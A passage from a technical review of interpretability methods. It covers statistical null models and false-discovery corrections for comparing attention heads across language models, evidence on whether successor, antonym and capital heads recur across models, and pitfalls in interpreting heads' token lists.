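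Shuffling also creates lists that no head could produce. For any head output h, the scores of tokens a and b differ by h·(u_a − u_b), where u_a and u_b are the tokens' output vectors. If "Paris" with and without a leading space have nearly the same output vector, their scores must always be similar, but shuffling could rank one first and the other 30,000th. A useful null model therefore randomizes the head and keeps the token vectors fixed.

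Elhelo and Geva check that few random matrices reach the 15% threshold for relation scores, which is the clearest example of a null model in a published head study. However, the entries of these matrices are independent random numbers, so in GPT-2 XL each matrix has rank 1,600, whereas a real W_OV has rank at most 64. All the rows of a real head's table are mixtures of the same 64 lists, so a chance match for one source token is more likely to come with matches for others. The test may therefore understate how often a random head would pass.

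A closer comparison keeps the head's singular values and randomizes its directions:

M_null = E · Q₁ · W_OV · Q₂ · U

Q₁ and Q₂ are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate vectors without changing their lengths. This null model preserves the rank of W_OV, the long token vectors and the near-duplicates. But trained heads may share general tendencies, such as writing along directions that affect common words, and a random rotation removes these too. Two trained heads with nothing more specific in common could therefore overlap more than rotated heads do.

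Comparing a trained model with a randomly initialized one has the same problem to a greater degree. Avrahamy and colleagues measured the kurtosis of neurons' token scores during the training of OLMo-2 7B. It was close to that of a normal distribution at the start and rose sharply early in training. The comparison may therefore show only that training made the scores less evenly spread.

Comparing trained components with others from the same layers avoids this problem. Avrahamy and colleagues made this comparison for neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

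To estimate the chance overlap for a pair of heads, the analyst can use the other heads in the same two layers. GPT-2 Medium has 16 heads per layer, so two layers from two such models give 15 × 15 = 225 pairs that include neither head being tested. It is hard to make sure that these other heads are unrelated. If several of them also supply capitals, the null overlap will be too high and the test may miss a real match. In Llama-3.1, small groups of heads share their key and value weights, and Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often have the same or similar relations. The comparison should at least leave out the heads that share a group with either head being tested.

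### Shuffling the source tokens

The remaining option is to shuffle which lists are compared. If the analyst has lists from heads A and B for many source tokens, the observed similarity is the average overlap between the two heads' lists for the same token, such as "France". For the null model, the analyst instead pairs each of A's lists with B's list for a randomly chosen source token.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this method to compare the internal vectors of whole layers. After R random shuffles, the p-value is

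p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the observed similarity) / (R + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real pairing as one of the possible pairings, so p is never zero. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

Shuffling keeps every list intact, including its recurring tokens and near-duplicates. Suppose the two heads' lists share eight tokens on average when the source is the same and seven when it is different. An overlap of seven is then expected regardless of the source, and only the one additional token is evidence that the heads respond to the source in the same way.

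The test therefore can't detect a shared function that doesn't depend on the source token. Two heads that promote the names of the months for every token would have the same overlap before and after shuffling, so the test would miss their obvious similarity. Same-layer heads are a better comparison for that kind of match.

The shuffle must also account for related sources. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that under the null model any pairing of sources would be as likely as the real one. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need restricted shuffles. For example, "France" with and without a leading space should move together. Shuffling countries only among other countries also makes the test more specific, because two heads would no longer pass just by treating countries differently from verbs.

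### Searching through every pair of heads

Comparing every head in one GPT-2 Medium model with every head in another gives 384 × 384 = 147,456 pairs. If no heads are related and each head's list is 50 tokens drawn at random from the same 2,000, about 1,065 pairs will still share five or more tokens. The 20 pairs with the most overlap would look like convincing examples of related heads, even though all the overlap is due to chance.

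This table adds made-up observed counts to the expected ones:

| Tokens shared | p-value | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed | Share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.0072 | 1,065 | 1,300 | 82% |
| 6 or more | 0.0012 | 182 | 390 | 47% |
| 7 or more | 0.00017 | 26 | 170 | 15% |
| 8 or more | 0.000021 | 3 | 80 | 4% |
| 10 or more | 0.00000018 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.1% |

The strictest common approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here, p must be at most 0.05/147,456, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, so only the 20 pairs in the last row pass. This keeps the probability of one or more false matches below 5%, but it discards many pairs that are probably real.

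Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict approach in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among the pairs that the analyst accepts. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

p_(i) ≤ i · q / m

and accepts the first i pairs. Here q is the false discovery rate that the analyst is willing to tolerate, such as 5%. In the table, the limit for the 80th pair is 80 × 0.05/147,456 = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Its p-value is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so all 80 pairs with eight or more shared tokens pass. The limit for the 170th pair is 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, but seven shared tokens have a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the procedure stops at eight.

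No such correction can fix p-values calculated from the wrong null model. If the lists draw on 2,000 tokens but the analyst calculates the p-values from the whole vocabulary, a pair of lists that shares two or more tokens gets a p-value of about 0.001 or less. Around 52,700 pairs would share that many by chance, and Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would declare all of them significant at q = 5%.

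### Pairs that share a head

The 147,456 pairs come from only 768 heads, so they aren't independent. If one head's list contains many recurring tokens, its overlap with all 384 heads in the other model will tend to be high. The average number of chance matches doesn't depend on whether the pairs are independent, but the variation around it does, so one model might produce a few hundred chance matches and another several thousand.

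Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. A stricter version works for any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 12.5 for this many pairs.

Similar problems can arise when the analyst correlates scores across heads. Elhelo and Geva report that all their correlations between relation scores and activity in Llama-3.1 8B have p-values of at most 3.9 × 10⁻¹²⁸, including one correlation of only 0.36. The model has 1,024 heads, and a correlation of 0.36 would need about four times as many independent observations to produce a p-value that small. Since they used four prompt templates, the calculation appears to count each head four times. The correlation would still be significant with 1,024 observations, but the reported p-value greatly exaggerates the evidence.

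### Testing the best match

Analysts often look only at each head's best match in the other model. In the example with 2,000 tokens, a head with no real counterpart has a 94% chance of sharing five or more tokens with at least one of the other model's 384 heads. The chance of sharing eight or more is 0.8%.

The maximum-statistic test accounts for this by repeating the search on shuffled data:

1. Shuffle model B's source tokens, using the same shuffle for every head.
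2. Recalculate the similarity of all 147,456 pairs.
3. Record the highest similarity.

After 999 repetitions, the analyst sorts the real maximum together with the 999 shuffled ones. A pair is significant at the 5% level if its similarity exceeds the 950th value from the bottom. Using one shuffle for all heads preserves the dependence between pairs that share a head. The test also needs only 999 shuffles, while testing each pair separately with the Bonferroni correction would need nearly three million for any p-value to be small enough to be significant.

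This test has been useful for comparing layers, where analysts also tend to report only the best match. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the best similarity between unrelated models was higher when the models had 128 layers than when they had two. Correcting each pair of layers separately left some of this inflation, but recomputing the maximum after each shuffle removed it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also uses this procedure to compare layers.

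The correction can change a conclusion without removing every similarity. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with matching text, using Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to account for the number of model pairs. The correlation between the language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a measure based on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

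### What to report

A p-value alone doesn't show how similar two heads are, because a tiny excess over chance can be significant if the analyst uses enough source tokens. Gröger and colleagues therefore also report a calibrated score,

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

where s is the observed similarity, s_max its highest possible value and τ the threshold from the null model. In the example, the 5% threshold for the best of all pairs is nine shared tokens out of 50, or 0.18. A pair that shares 20 tokens has a raw overlap of 0.40 and a calibrated score of (0.40 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.27. A pair that shares nine scores zero. The score depends on the null model and the significance level, so readers need to know both.

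A confidence interval should reflect how much the result could change with a different sample. The overlap between two particular lists computed from weights is exact, so it has no sampling error. If the analyst averages over 200 source tokens, resampling those tokens shows how much the average depends on which ones were chosen. The analyst should keep near-duplicate tokens together when resampling. For a claim about what share of one model's heads have a counterpart in another, the analyst should resample heads rather than pairs of heads.

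The overlap expected by chance also grows with the square of the list length, k. With a pool of 2,000 tokens, unrelated lists share an average of 0.05 tokens at k = 10, 1.25 at k = 50 and 20 at k = 200. The Jaccard index rises from about 0.003 to 0.05 over that range, even though the heads are no more alike. An analyst should report the excess over chance for several values of k. Anyone who reports only the k with the strongest result has to choose the strongest k again for each shuffle.

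When Avrahamy and colleagues ran their search four times from different random starting points on 50 neurons, matching directions had top-token lists with an average Jaccard index of 0.8. This shows that the search is stable, but all four runs used the same trained model. Testing whether training reliably produces a certain head requires models trained from different random seeds.

A weak criterion for a match can make replication look easier than it is. Suppose an analyst takes a head from one of five separately trained GPT-2 Medium models and looks for a match in each of the other four. If five shared tokens count as a match, the analyst has a 77% chance of finding one in all four models even when the head has no real counterpart. For a stronger test, the analyst can choose each match using half of the source tokens and measure the overlap on the other half, so that the search doesn't inflate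 the result.

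## Which kinds of head recur across models

GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 all contain attention heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday". This shows that the models share a function, but not that the heads are at similar depths or that a particular head in GPT-2 corresponds to one in Llama-2. Two models could both have heads that map countries to their capitals even if those heads are in different layers, differ in number and have nothing else in common.

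*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) also separates function from position. It adds three more ways components could correspond: when they develop during training, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Two components must at least share a function to count as the same.

### Successor heads

Gould and colleagues looked for heads that move one step forward in an ordered sequence. They used eight sequences:

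| Sequence | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 1 to 200 |
| Number words | one to twenty |
| Ordinal words | first to tenth |
| Days | Monday to Sunday |
| Shortened days | Mon to Sun |
| Months | January to December |
| Shortened months | Jan to Dec |
| Letters | A to Z |

They included variants of each token, such as "Monday" with and without a leading space. "Sunday" leads back to "Monday" and "December" to "January", but "Z" has no successor.

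The score comes from the weights alone, using effective embeddings on the input side. For a source token s with successor t in the sequence S, a head succeeds if t has a higher score than every other token in S. The successor score is the share of successes:

score(M) = (1 / |D|) · Σ_(s,t)∈D 1[M_st > M_sv for every other v in S]

Here D is the set of all pairs from the eight sequences. Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if its score is above one half.

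This test is looser than the relation score, but it is stricter in one way because the input, such as "Monday", is one of the competitors. A head that only copies its input therefore fails, however similar the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are. A head with random scores would pick the right day one time in seven and the right number one time in 200, so passing by chance is very unlikely.

However, a head can pass the threshold without handling all eight sequences. In a tokenizer that stores all 200 numbers as single tokens, numbers account for about 199 of the 290 steps, not counting variants, so a head that handled only numbers would pass.

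Gould and colleagues found successor heads in all three model families they studied, in models that date from 2019 to 2023 and have between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They describe this as evidence for a weak form of universality, the hypothesis that different networks develop common internal representations.

### Features for the last digit

Gould and colleagues studied the highest-scoring successor head in Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12, to find out how such heads work. They trained a sparse autoencoder to break the output of the first feed-forward layer into features. For each number, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number.

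Numbers with the same last digit often depended on the same feature. For each last digit, a single feature was the most important one for 58.5% of the numbers ending in that digit, on average. Averaging over 100 training runs of the autoencoder gave ten "mod 10" features, f₀ to f₉, one for each remainder after division by 10. The feature f₂ is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February". The vocabulary projection f₂·W_OV·U gives high scores to numbers that end in 3.

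These features could have been an artefact of the autoencoder, so Gould and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to read the last digit from number tokens. The classifier, without further training, gave the correct remainder for 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven sequences.

They then edited the head's input. Subtracting a multiple of f₅ from the input for "fifth" and adding the same multiple of f₇ should make the head treat that input as "seventh". After this edit, the head did promote "eighth" above the other ordinal words. When the new digit was larger than the old one, these edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. The edits did not work for days or letters.

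Edits to a smaller digit also tended to fail. For the numbers 20 to 29, the result was ten too high in two thirds of these cases. The head favours tokens later in a sequence over earlier ones, but the mod 10 features don't have this bias, so the head must also use other information about the number.

A separate experiment split each token's vector into one part for its position in a sequence and another for which sequence it belongs to. Combining the position of "February" with the sequence of "Monday" should give "Tuesday". The combined vectors decoded to the right token for all held-out pairs, and the method also worked for most Roman numerals, which the researchers had left out of training. However, the successor head did not always promote the right successor when given the combined vectors.

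Gould and colleagues report similar numeric representations in other models, which would mean that the models share a way of representing order as well as the ability to count. But the detailed experiments cover only one head in one model, and they are better evidence that models share a kind of feature than that they share every detail of a mechanism.

### A successor head's other tasks

The same head in Pythia-1.4B does more than find successors. Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the final stream with its average and measured how much worse the prediction became. Four patterns stood out among the predictions that the head improved:

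- **Succession.** After "14- and", the next token is "15".
- **Acronyms.** After "Microsoft Test Manager (", it is "MT".
- **Copying.** The next token has already appeared in the text.
- **Greater-than.** The head attends to "first", and the next token is "third".

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss, and 28.7% fitted none of the four patterns. These figures depend on simple rules. A case counted as succession if the correct token was the successor of any of the five tokens the head attended to most, which can happen by coincidence. In another experiment, successor heads were necessary for continuing numbered lists.

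Successor heads in two models share a function, but they aren't fully equivalent if only one of them also completes acronyms. The successor score can't reveal this difference because it tests only succession.

### Antonym heads

Some heads map words to their opposites, such as "hot" to "cold". An informal comparison tested 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters on 54 pairs of opposites. For each of the 108 words, a head succeeded if the opposite scored higher than the other words on the list. The best head in Pythia-1B succeeded for a little over 60% of the words. Some of its errors are debatable. For example, it maps "loud" to "soft", but the list pairs "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard".

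Eleven of the 13 models appear to have an antonym head, judging by eye from the pattern of scores. In the other two, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the best heads promote both a word and its opposite.

Chance would give a success rate of about 1%, but that is a weak baseline. The list is mostly unrelated pairs, so the opposite of "hot" may be the only other word on it about temperature. A head that promoted every word related to its input, except the input itself, would do as well as one that promoted only opposites. The relation score Elhelo and Geva used for antonyms is a harder test.

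The antonym heads also have similar eigenvalues. An eigenvalue λ of W_OV is a number for which some vector v satisfies

v · W_OV = λ · v

so a negative eigenvalue means that the head reverses a direction. Rotating the model's internal coordinates by a matrix R changes W_OV to Rᵀ·W_OV·R but leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, which makes them useful for comparing separately trained models. In almost all the best antonym heads, the largest eigenvalues are negative and nearly real.

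We would expect negative eigenvalues if an antonym head reversed a direction that separates "hot" from "cold". But a head that suppresses copies should also reverse directions, so negative eigenvalues don't identify antonym heads specifically. An attempt to isolate the reversed directions and edit them was inconclusive. Ablation, which replaced a head's output with its average, gave mixed support. Ablating the highest-scoring head damaged antonym prediction more than ablating any other head in only two of four models.

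### Twenty relations in six models

Elhelo and Geva use a method called MAPS to score attention heads on predefined relations. They report that the highest score for a given relation is similar across models, despite differences in architecture and training data, and illustrate this with several relations in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3.1 70B.

All three models have heads that supply capitals, but the best such head in Llama-3.1 8B scores only about half as high as the best in either Pythia model. The ability may be concentrated in one strong head or spread across weaker ones.

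In all the models, many heads implement a relation to varying degrees, with no sharp division between a few specialists and the rest. Pythia 12B has 31 capital heads and Llama-3.1 8B has five, so they cannot all be paired one to one. In GPT-2 Medium, Elhelo and Geva recovered the copying and capital heads that an earlier study had identified, and found 46 others with similar operations.

Many heads also have relations from more than one of the four categories. The share of classified heads that do so varies by model:

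| Model | Heads with relations from several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally falls as models get larger, with Llama-3.1 8B as an exception. Their figures don't isolate an effect of size, though it would make sense for a model with more heads to divide its functions more finely. The share doesn't change with size within either family, even though the larger Llama model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller one. It falls only between families, which also differ in their training data, vocabularies and architecture. Elhelo and Geva also used longer lists when scoring relations for the Llama models.

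### Heads that share keys and values

Llama-3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in which the heads in a group share key and value weights but each head keeps its own query and output weights. Each group has four heads in the 8B model and eight in the 70B model. Elhelo and Geva suggest that this structure may explain why the 8B model has so few heads with relations from several categories.

As mentioned earlier, heads in the same group often have the same relation. Sometimes one promotes what another suppresses. The formula for the token-to-token map makes both unsurprising. For head h in group g, the row for token s is

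m_s = (e_s · W_V^(g)) · W_O^(h) · U

The part in brackets is the same for every head in the group, so they all extract the same information from "France". Only W_O^(h) can make them write something different. If this information is enough to identify the country's capital, one head can promote "Paris" while another suppresses it.

Heads in one group share value weights, so they are not independent examples of a recurring function. The five heads above the threshold for capitals in Llama-3.1 8B could depend on as few as two sets of value weights. Comparing the number of capital heads in Llama-3.1 and Pythia therefore partly compares how the two architectures share weights. A Pythia head may also have several equally good counterparts in one Llama group, in which case it might be better to match it to the whole group.

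### Similar depth and varying layers

There is also some evidence, though weaker, about where these heads occur. In every model that Elhelo and Geva studied, the heads with predefined relations are mostly in the middle and upper layers. This may partly reflect the method, since heads in early layers may do work that token pairs can't express.

Yamagiwa and colleagues list several known types of head in two small models from different developers, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Each model has three negative name movers, the type that suppresses the correct name in GPT-2 Small, and all six are in the last third of their model's 24 layers. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, are in layers 7 to 18 of BLOOM and 9 to 16 of Qwen. The types recur at roughly similar depths, but when a type is spread over a dozen layers,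 depth doesn't show which head in one model corresponds to a particular head in the other. Dar and colleagues aligned separately trained BERT models by projecting their weights onto the vocabulary, but they matched whole layers rather than individual heads.

The 2025 study of generalizability tested place more directly, in models that differ as little as possible. It covers nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head, it measures the average attention to the previous token over a text of n tokens:

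(1 / (n − 1)) · Σ_i a_i,i−1, for i from 2 to n

The highest value in each model changes very regularly during training, and the training step alone explains 95% of the variance across all seeds and sizes. Strong attention to the previous token emerges after about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens of text. Larger models develop it slightly earlier and reach higher values.

The location is less regular. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads tend to form in layer 3 for some random seeds and layer 4 for others.

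This result concerns where heads attend, and the study did not test what they contribute to predictions. A head that always attends to the previous token could copy it, promote its plural or write something that only later heads use, so regular timing is not evidence that the heads' token lists are alike.

### Stability across training runs

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares a much larger set of models trained from different seeds. The researchers trained 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each design with GPT-2 Small's architecture. They gave the copies the same prompts, recorded each head's matrix of attention weights and compared the matrices by cosine similarity. A head's stability is its similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer of each other copy, averaged over those copies.

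In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched a head at the same depth. Heads in the middle layers more often matched one in a neighbouring layer. This supports a rough correspondence between layers.

It is less clear how similar two heads with a stability of 0.70 are. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even very different heads have some similarity. Suppose that one head attends equally to all available tokens and another attends only to the previous one. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

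√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for five tokens, 0.54 for ten and 0.30 for 50. The study found that stability drops sharply as prompts get longer, and part of this drop could come from the measure itself.

Heads in the early and late layers can also have high stability simply because they tend to resemble the other heads in their own layer, so many candidates would match them well. The middle layers contain the most distinctive heads, and the procedure matches these least well. The procedure also lets several heads share the same best match, so it doesn't test for a one-to-one pairing.

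Whether a head recurs can also depend on the training method. In the eight- and twelve-layer designs, copies trained with AdamW, an optimizer that applies a separate penalty to large weights, had more stable heads than copies trained with Adam, although the models predicted text about equally well.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads in all the designs, so copies of a model could reach similar internal states while dividing the work differently among their heads. But the comparison uses different measures for the stream and the heads, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much.

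### Sixty-seven models on the same text

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 open models with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. For each head, they measured how much attention a token at position j receives on average, multiplied by the length of the vector that the head writes from it:

(1 / n) · Σ_i a_ij · ‖x_j · W_OV‖

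This leaves out normalization and biases. Adding it up over all the heads in a model shows which tokens in a document the model draws on most. Models largely agreed on this. On average, a model's ranking of the tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus for the same document, and 0.02 with their consensus for a different document.

Summing it over tokens instead gives each head's share of the total. These shares were nearly the same across different sets of documents within a model (correlation 0.99), but much less similar between models with different architectures (0.37).

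To get this second figure, Maiorca and colleagues assumed that heads in different models have no correspondence, so they grouped each model's heads into ten bands by depth and compared the totals instead of trying to match heads. The low correlation shows that models distribute their attention differently across layers. It isn't evidence that heads don't match, because two models could have many matching heads and still produce this result if the heads were at different depths or had different strengths.

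The comparison accounts for how much a head writes, but not what it writes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the heads with W_OV = 2I and W_OV = −2I write vectors of the same length. If they attended to the same tokens, they would have the same profile, although one promotes "Paris" and the other suppresses it. Conversely, two heads with identical token lists would have different profiles if one attended to country names more often.

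### Matching a relation and matching a head

The studies support different claims, and none of them establishes that individual heads match one to one:

| Study | Same function | Similar place | One-to-one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor heads, Gould and colleagues | Yes, for succession | Not established | Not tested |
| Antonym heads in 13 models | Probably, in 11 models | Not established | Not tested |
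| MAPS, Elhelo and Geva | Yes, for many predefined relations | Mostly middle and upper layers | Not tested |
| Previous-token heads in Pythia | Only for attention | Inconsistent | Not tested |
| Attention across training seeds | Only for attention | Mostly the same layer, less so in the middle | Not tested, since heads can share a match |
| Attention in 67 models, Maiorca and colleagues | Not tested for individual heads | Weak similarity in how attention varies with depth | Assumed not to exist |

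The evidence for shared output functions comes from testing every model for the same predefined relation. These tests can show that the relation recurs, but they cover only a small part of each head. The eight ordered sequences contain a few hundred of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Two heads could have identical successor scores and still promote completely different tokens for nearly all the others. The search also selects the best head in each model for that relation, so it will tend to make the models look more alike than a comparison of all their heads would.

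Testing whether whole heads recur would require tokens that weren't used to select the heads. An analyst could find the best successor head in each of several models trained from different seeds, then compare those heads' rows of M for ordinary words that belong to no sequence. If the successor heads still matched each other more closely than they matched any other heads, including those from the same layers, this would be evidence that they have more in common than succession. If the similarity disappeared, succession would still be a recurring function, but each model's successor head would combine it with different functions.

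## When shared tokens do not mean shared function

Two successor heads can both promote "Tuesday" after "Monday" and have little else in common. Similar token lists raise the same problem for heads of any kind. An analyst who concludes from two lists that the heads do the same thing is making three inferences:

| Inference | Why it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens on the list share a theme | People find themes in unrelated or ambiguous tokens | Label real and shuffled lists without knowing which is which |
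| The theme is what the head computes | The head does several things, or something that no token names | Predict its scores for unseen tokens, then remove it and compare the damage with control tasks |
| A similar list elsewhere marks the same computation | The heads attend to different things | Compare where they attend |

These problems remain even when common words and glitch tokens don't explain the overlap.

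### Three explanations for one list

Here is an invented example. At the end of "The train from Lyon crossed France and stopped in Paris", a head's output ranks "Paris", "France", "French" and "Lyon" highest, each of which is a single token. At least three functions would produce this list:

- The head copies names from the text. "French" isn't in the sentence, but its output vector resembles that of "France".
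- The head promotes words associated with the topic, which is France.
- The head maps countries to their capitals. It attends to "France" and promotes "Paris", and the other three tokens score highly because their vectors resemble that of "Paris".

Another sentence with the same three names would fit all three explanations equally well. The analyst needs prompts, or rows of M, for which the explanations predict different tokens:

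| Test | Copying | Topic association | Country to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "The train crossed France" | France, French | All four tokens | Paris |
| Prompt: "The train left Lyon" | Lyon | All four tokens | None of the four in particular |
| Row of M for "Australia" | Australia, Australian | Sydney, Melbourne, Australian | Canberra |
| Row of M for "table" | table, tables | chair, kitchen | No prediction |

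"Australia" is a better test than "Japan". Tokyo is both Japan's capital and its best-known city, so a head that promotes anything Japanese might also rank "Tokyo" first.

The results will be less tidy than the table because similar tokens get similar scores and some tokens score highly in every row. Suppose that in the Australia row "Canberra" scores 3.0 and "Sydney" 3.5, while in the rows for other countries they average 0.5 and 2.0. "Sydney" still ranks higher in the Australia row, but "Canberra" is 2.5 above its average for other countries and "Sydney" is only 1.5 above. This comparison favours the capital explanation, although the ranking alone would not.

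More than one explanation can be correct. If the row for "table" has "table" at the top and the row for "Australia" has "Canberra", the head may copy most words but supply capitals for countries. The prompts also show whether the head attends to the country, which the rows can't show.

### Whether the tokens share a theme

Word fragments make it easy to see a theme that isn't there. If the fifth token on the list were "Mar", it could equally be the start of "Marseille", "March" or "Marxism", but an analyst who had already settled on France would probably read it as "Marseille". Looking at how real texts continue when the head strongly promotes "Mar" would help show which word it begins.

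Whole words can be ambiguous too. "Spring", "fall" and "march" could be a list about the calendar or about movement. M has one row and one column for each token, whatever the token means in context. If the row for "bank" has both "loan" and "river" near the top, the head may still have only one function, which is to promote words that often occur near "bank" in either of its meanings.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this confuses studies of feed-forward neurons. They took 407 nouns and verbs with several meanings from a collection of texts in which human annotators had marked the meaning of each word. Then they compared the neurons' activity at the word in pairs of sentences of four kinds:

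| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money, "bank" of a river |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

They summarize the result with the ratio

R_lex = (O_word − O_meaning) / (O_both − O_neither)

where O is the average overlap in activity when the sentences share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. R_lex is positive if a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning.

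It was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. When a neuron responded to apparently unrelated inputs, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated it shared a word. The 57% figure applies only to Ait Hou and Hwa's dataset of ambiguous words.

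It is less clear how much of the effect arises inside the network. In GPT-2, R_lex falls from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. It is between 0.71 and 0.88 for plain token embeddings, which are identical for both meanings of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the neurons don't merely inherit the effect from the embeddings, but by their own criterion R_lex would have to be higher in the neurons than in the embeddings. The figures seem to fit a simpler account, in which the network starts with the word and gradually computes its meaning.

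They studied neurons rather than heads, but the problem is at least as serious for M, because each row starts from a plain embedding. Replacing E with the effective embedding, which also depends only on the token, doesn't help. Two heads can therefore have similar rows for "bank" even if one is mostly active in texts about money and the other in texts about rivers.

### Labels that fit only the examples

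Even if every token had only one meaning, an analyst who writes a label after seeing the list could usually find one that fits. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder feature that was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". In their data, the feature responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so the label is clearly wrong. Their own interpretation, that the feature represents a word's form, isn't convincing either, because a feature that responds to so many words can't do much to tell them apart.

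Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's label that looks right on one dataset may not fit another. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described events such as an air battle, and those from a collection of novels were about characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

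To find out how readily people see such patterns, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it was a top-ten list or a random selection. Two people judged each set:

| Ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% |

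The neurons look meaningful when compared with random sentences, but not when compared with random directions. The third row also shows the risk of relying on a single annotator, who would have seen a pattern in about a third of the random sets (14% plus half of 38%).

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns in random directions mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in vector space. Sentences about similar things have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to one another. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different group of similar sentences furthest along a given direction.

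The same thing can happen with token lists. Related words tend to enter a list together, so even a random vector multiplied by U may have several related words at the top. A list computed from weights doesn't depend on a dataset, which removes one source of the illusion, but the analyst still chooses which source tokens to examine, and a different choice may suggest a different theme.

Blind labelling can measure this. The analyst mixes three kinds of lists and gives them to people who don't know which is which:

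1. Real lists from the heads.
2. Shuffled lists, made by exchanging tokens between the real lists.
3. Lists from random vectors multiplied by U.

Shuffling preserves how often each token appears but separates related words, while random vectors keep them together. If people find themes in the real lists more often than in the shuffled lists, but no more often than in the random-vector lists, the themes probably come from U and not from the heads. A second group can then try to pick which of five lists each label describes. A label vague enough to fit every list would do no better than chance (20%).

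### Functions that the list leaves out

A list can have a real theme that describes only part of what the head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining attention heads on ordinary text and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic. One early head was already known to help track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. They found that it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front.

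Such a head is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated things. Its inputs and outputs for the three behaviours formed separate clusters, which supports this interpretation. Luger and colleagues point out that a polysemantic neuron always writes along the same direction, so its output alone doesn't indicate to later components which concept activated it, whereas a head can keep its functions separate by writing in different directions. This is a reason to examine rows of M separately, because a single token list averaged over many texts would combine line breaks, word endings and years.

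This head also shows that the vocabulary may have no token for what a head does. Tokens can describe "Paris" or "plural", but no token means "40 characters since the last line break". The projection will still rank every token, and some may appear to share a theme. Many heads in early layers may also have functions that no token describes. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may compute general-purpose features for later layers instead of writing in output coordinates.

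### Separating mixed concepts with ROTATE

If a list is confusing because it mixes several concepts, it may be possible to separate them. This is the aim of ROTATE, the kurtosis-based search that Avrahamy and colleagues applied to feed-forward neurons. It assumes that a direction for a single concept has higher kurtosis than a mixture. For a neuron's weight vector w, the method looks for a rotated vector v = w·R that minimizes

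L = −λ · log(1 + Kurt(v·U)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

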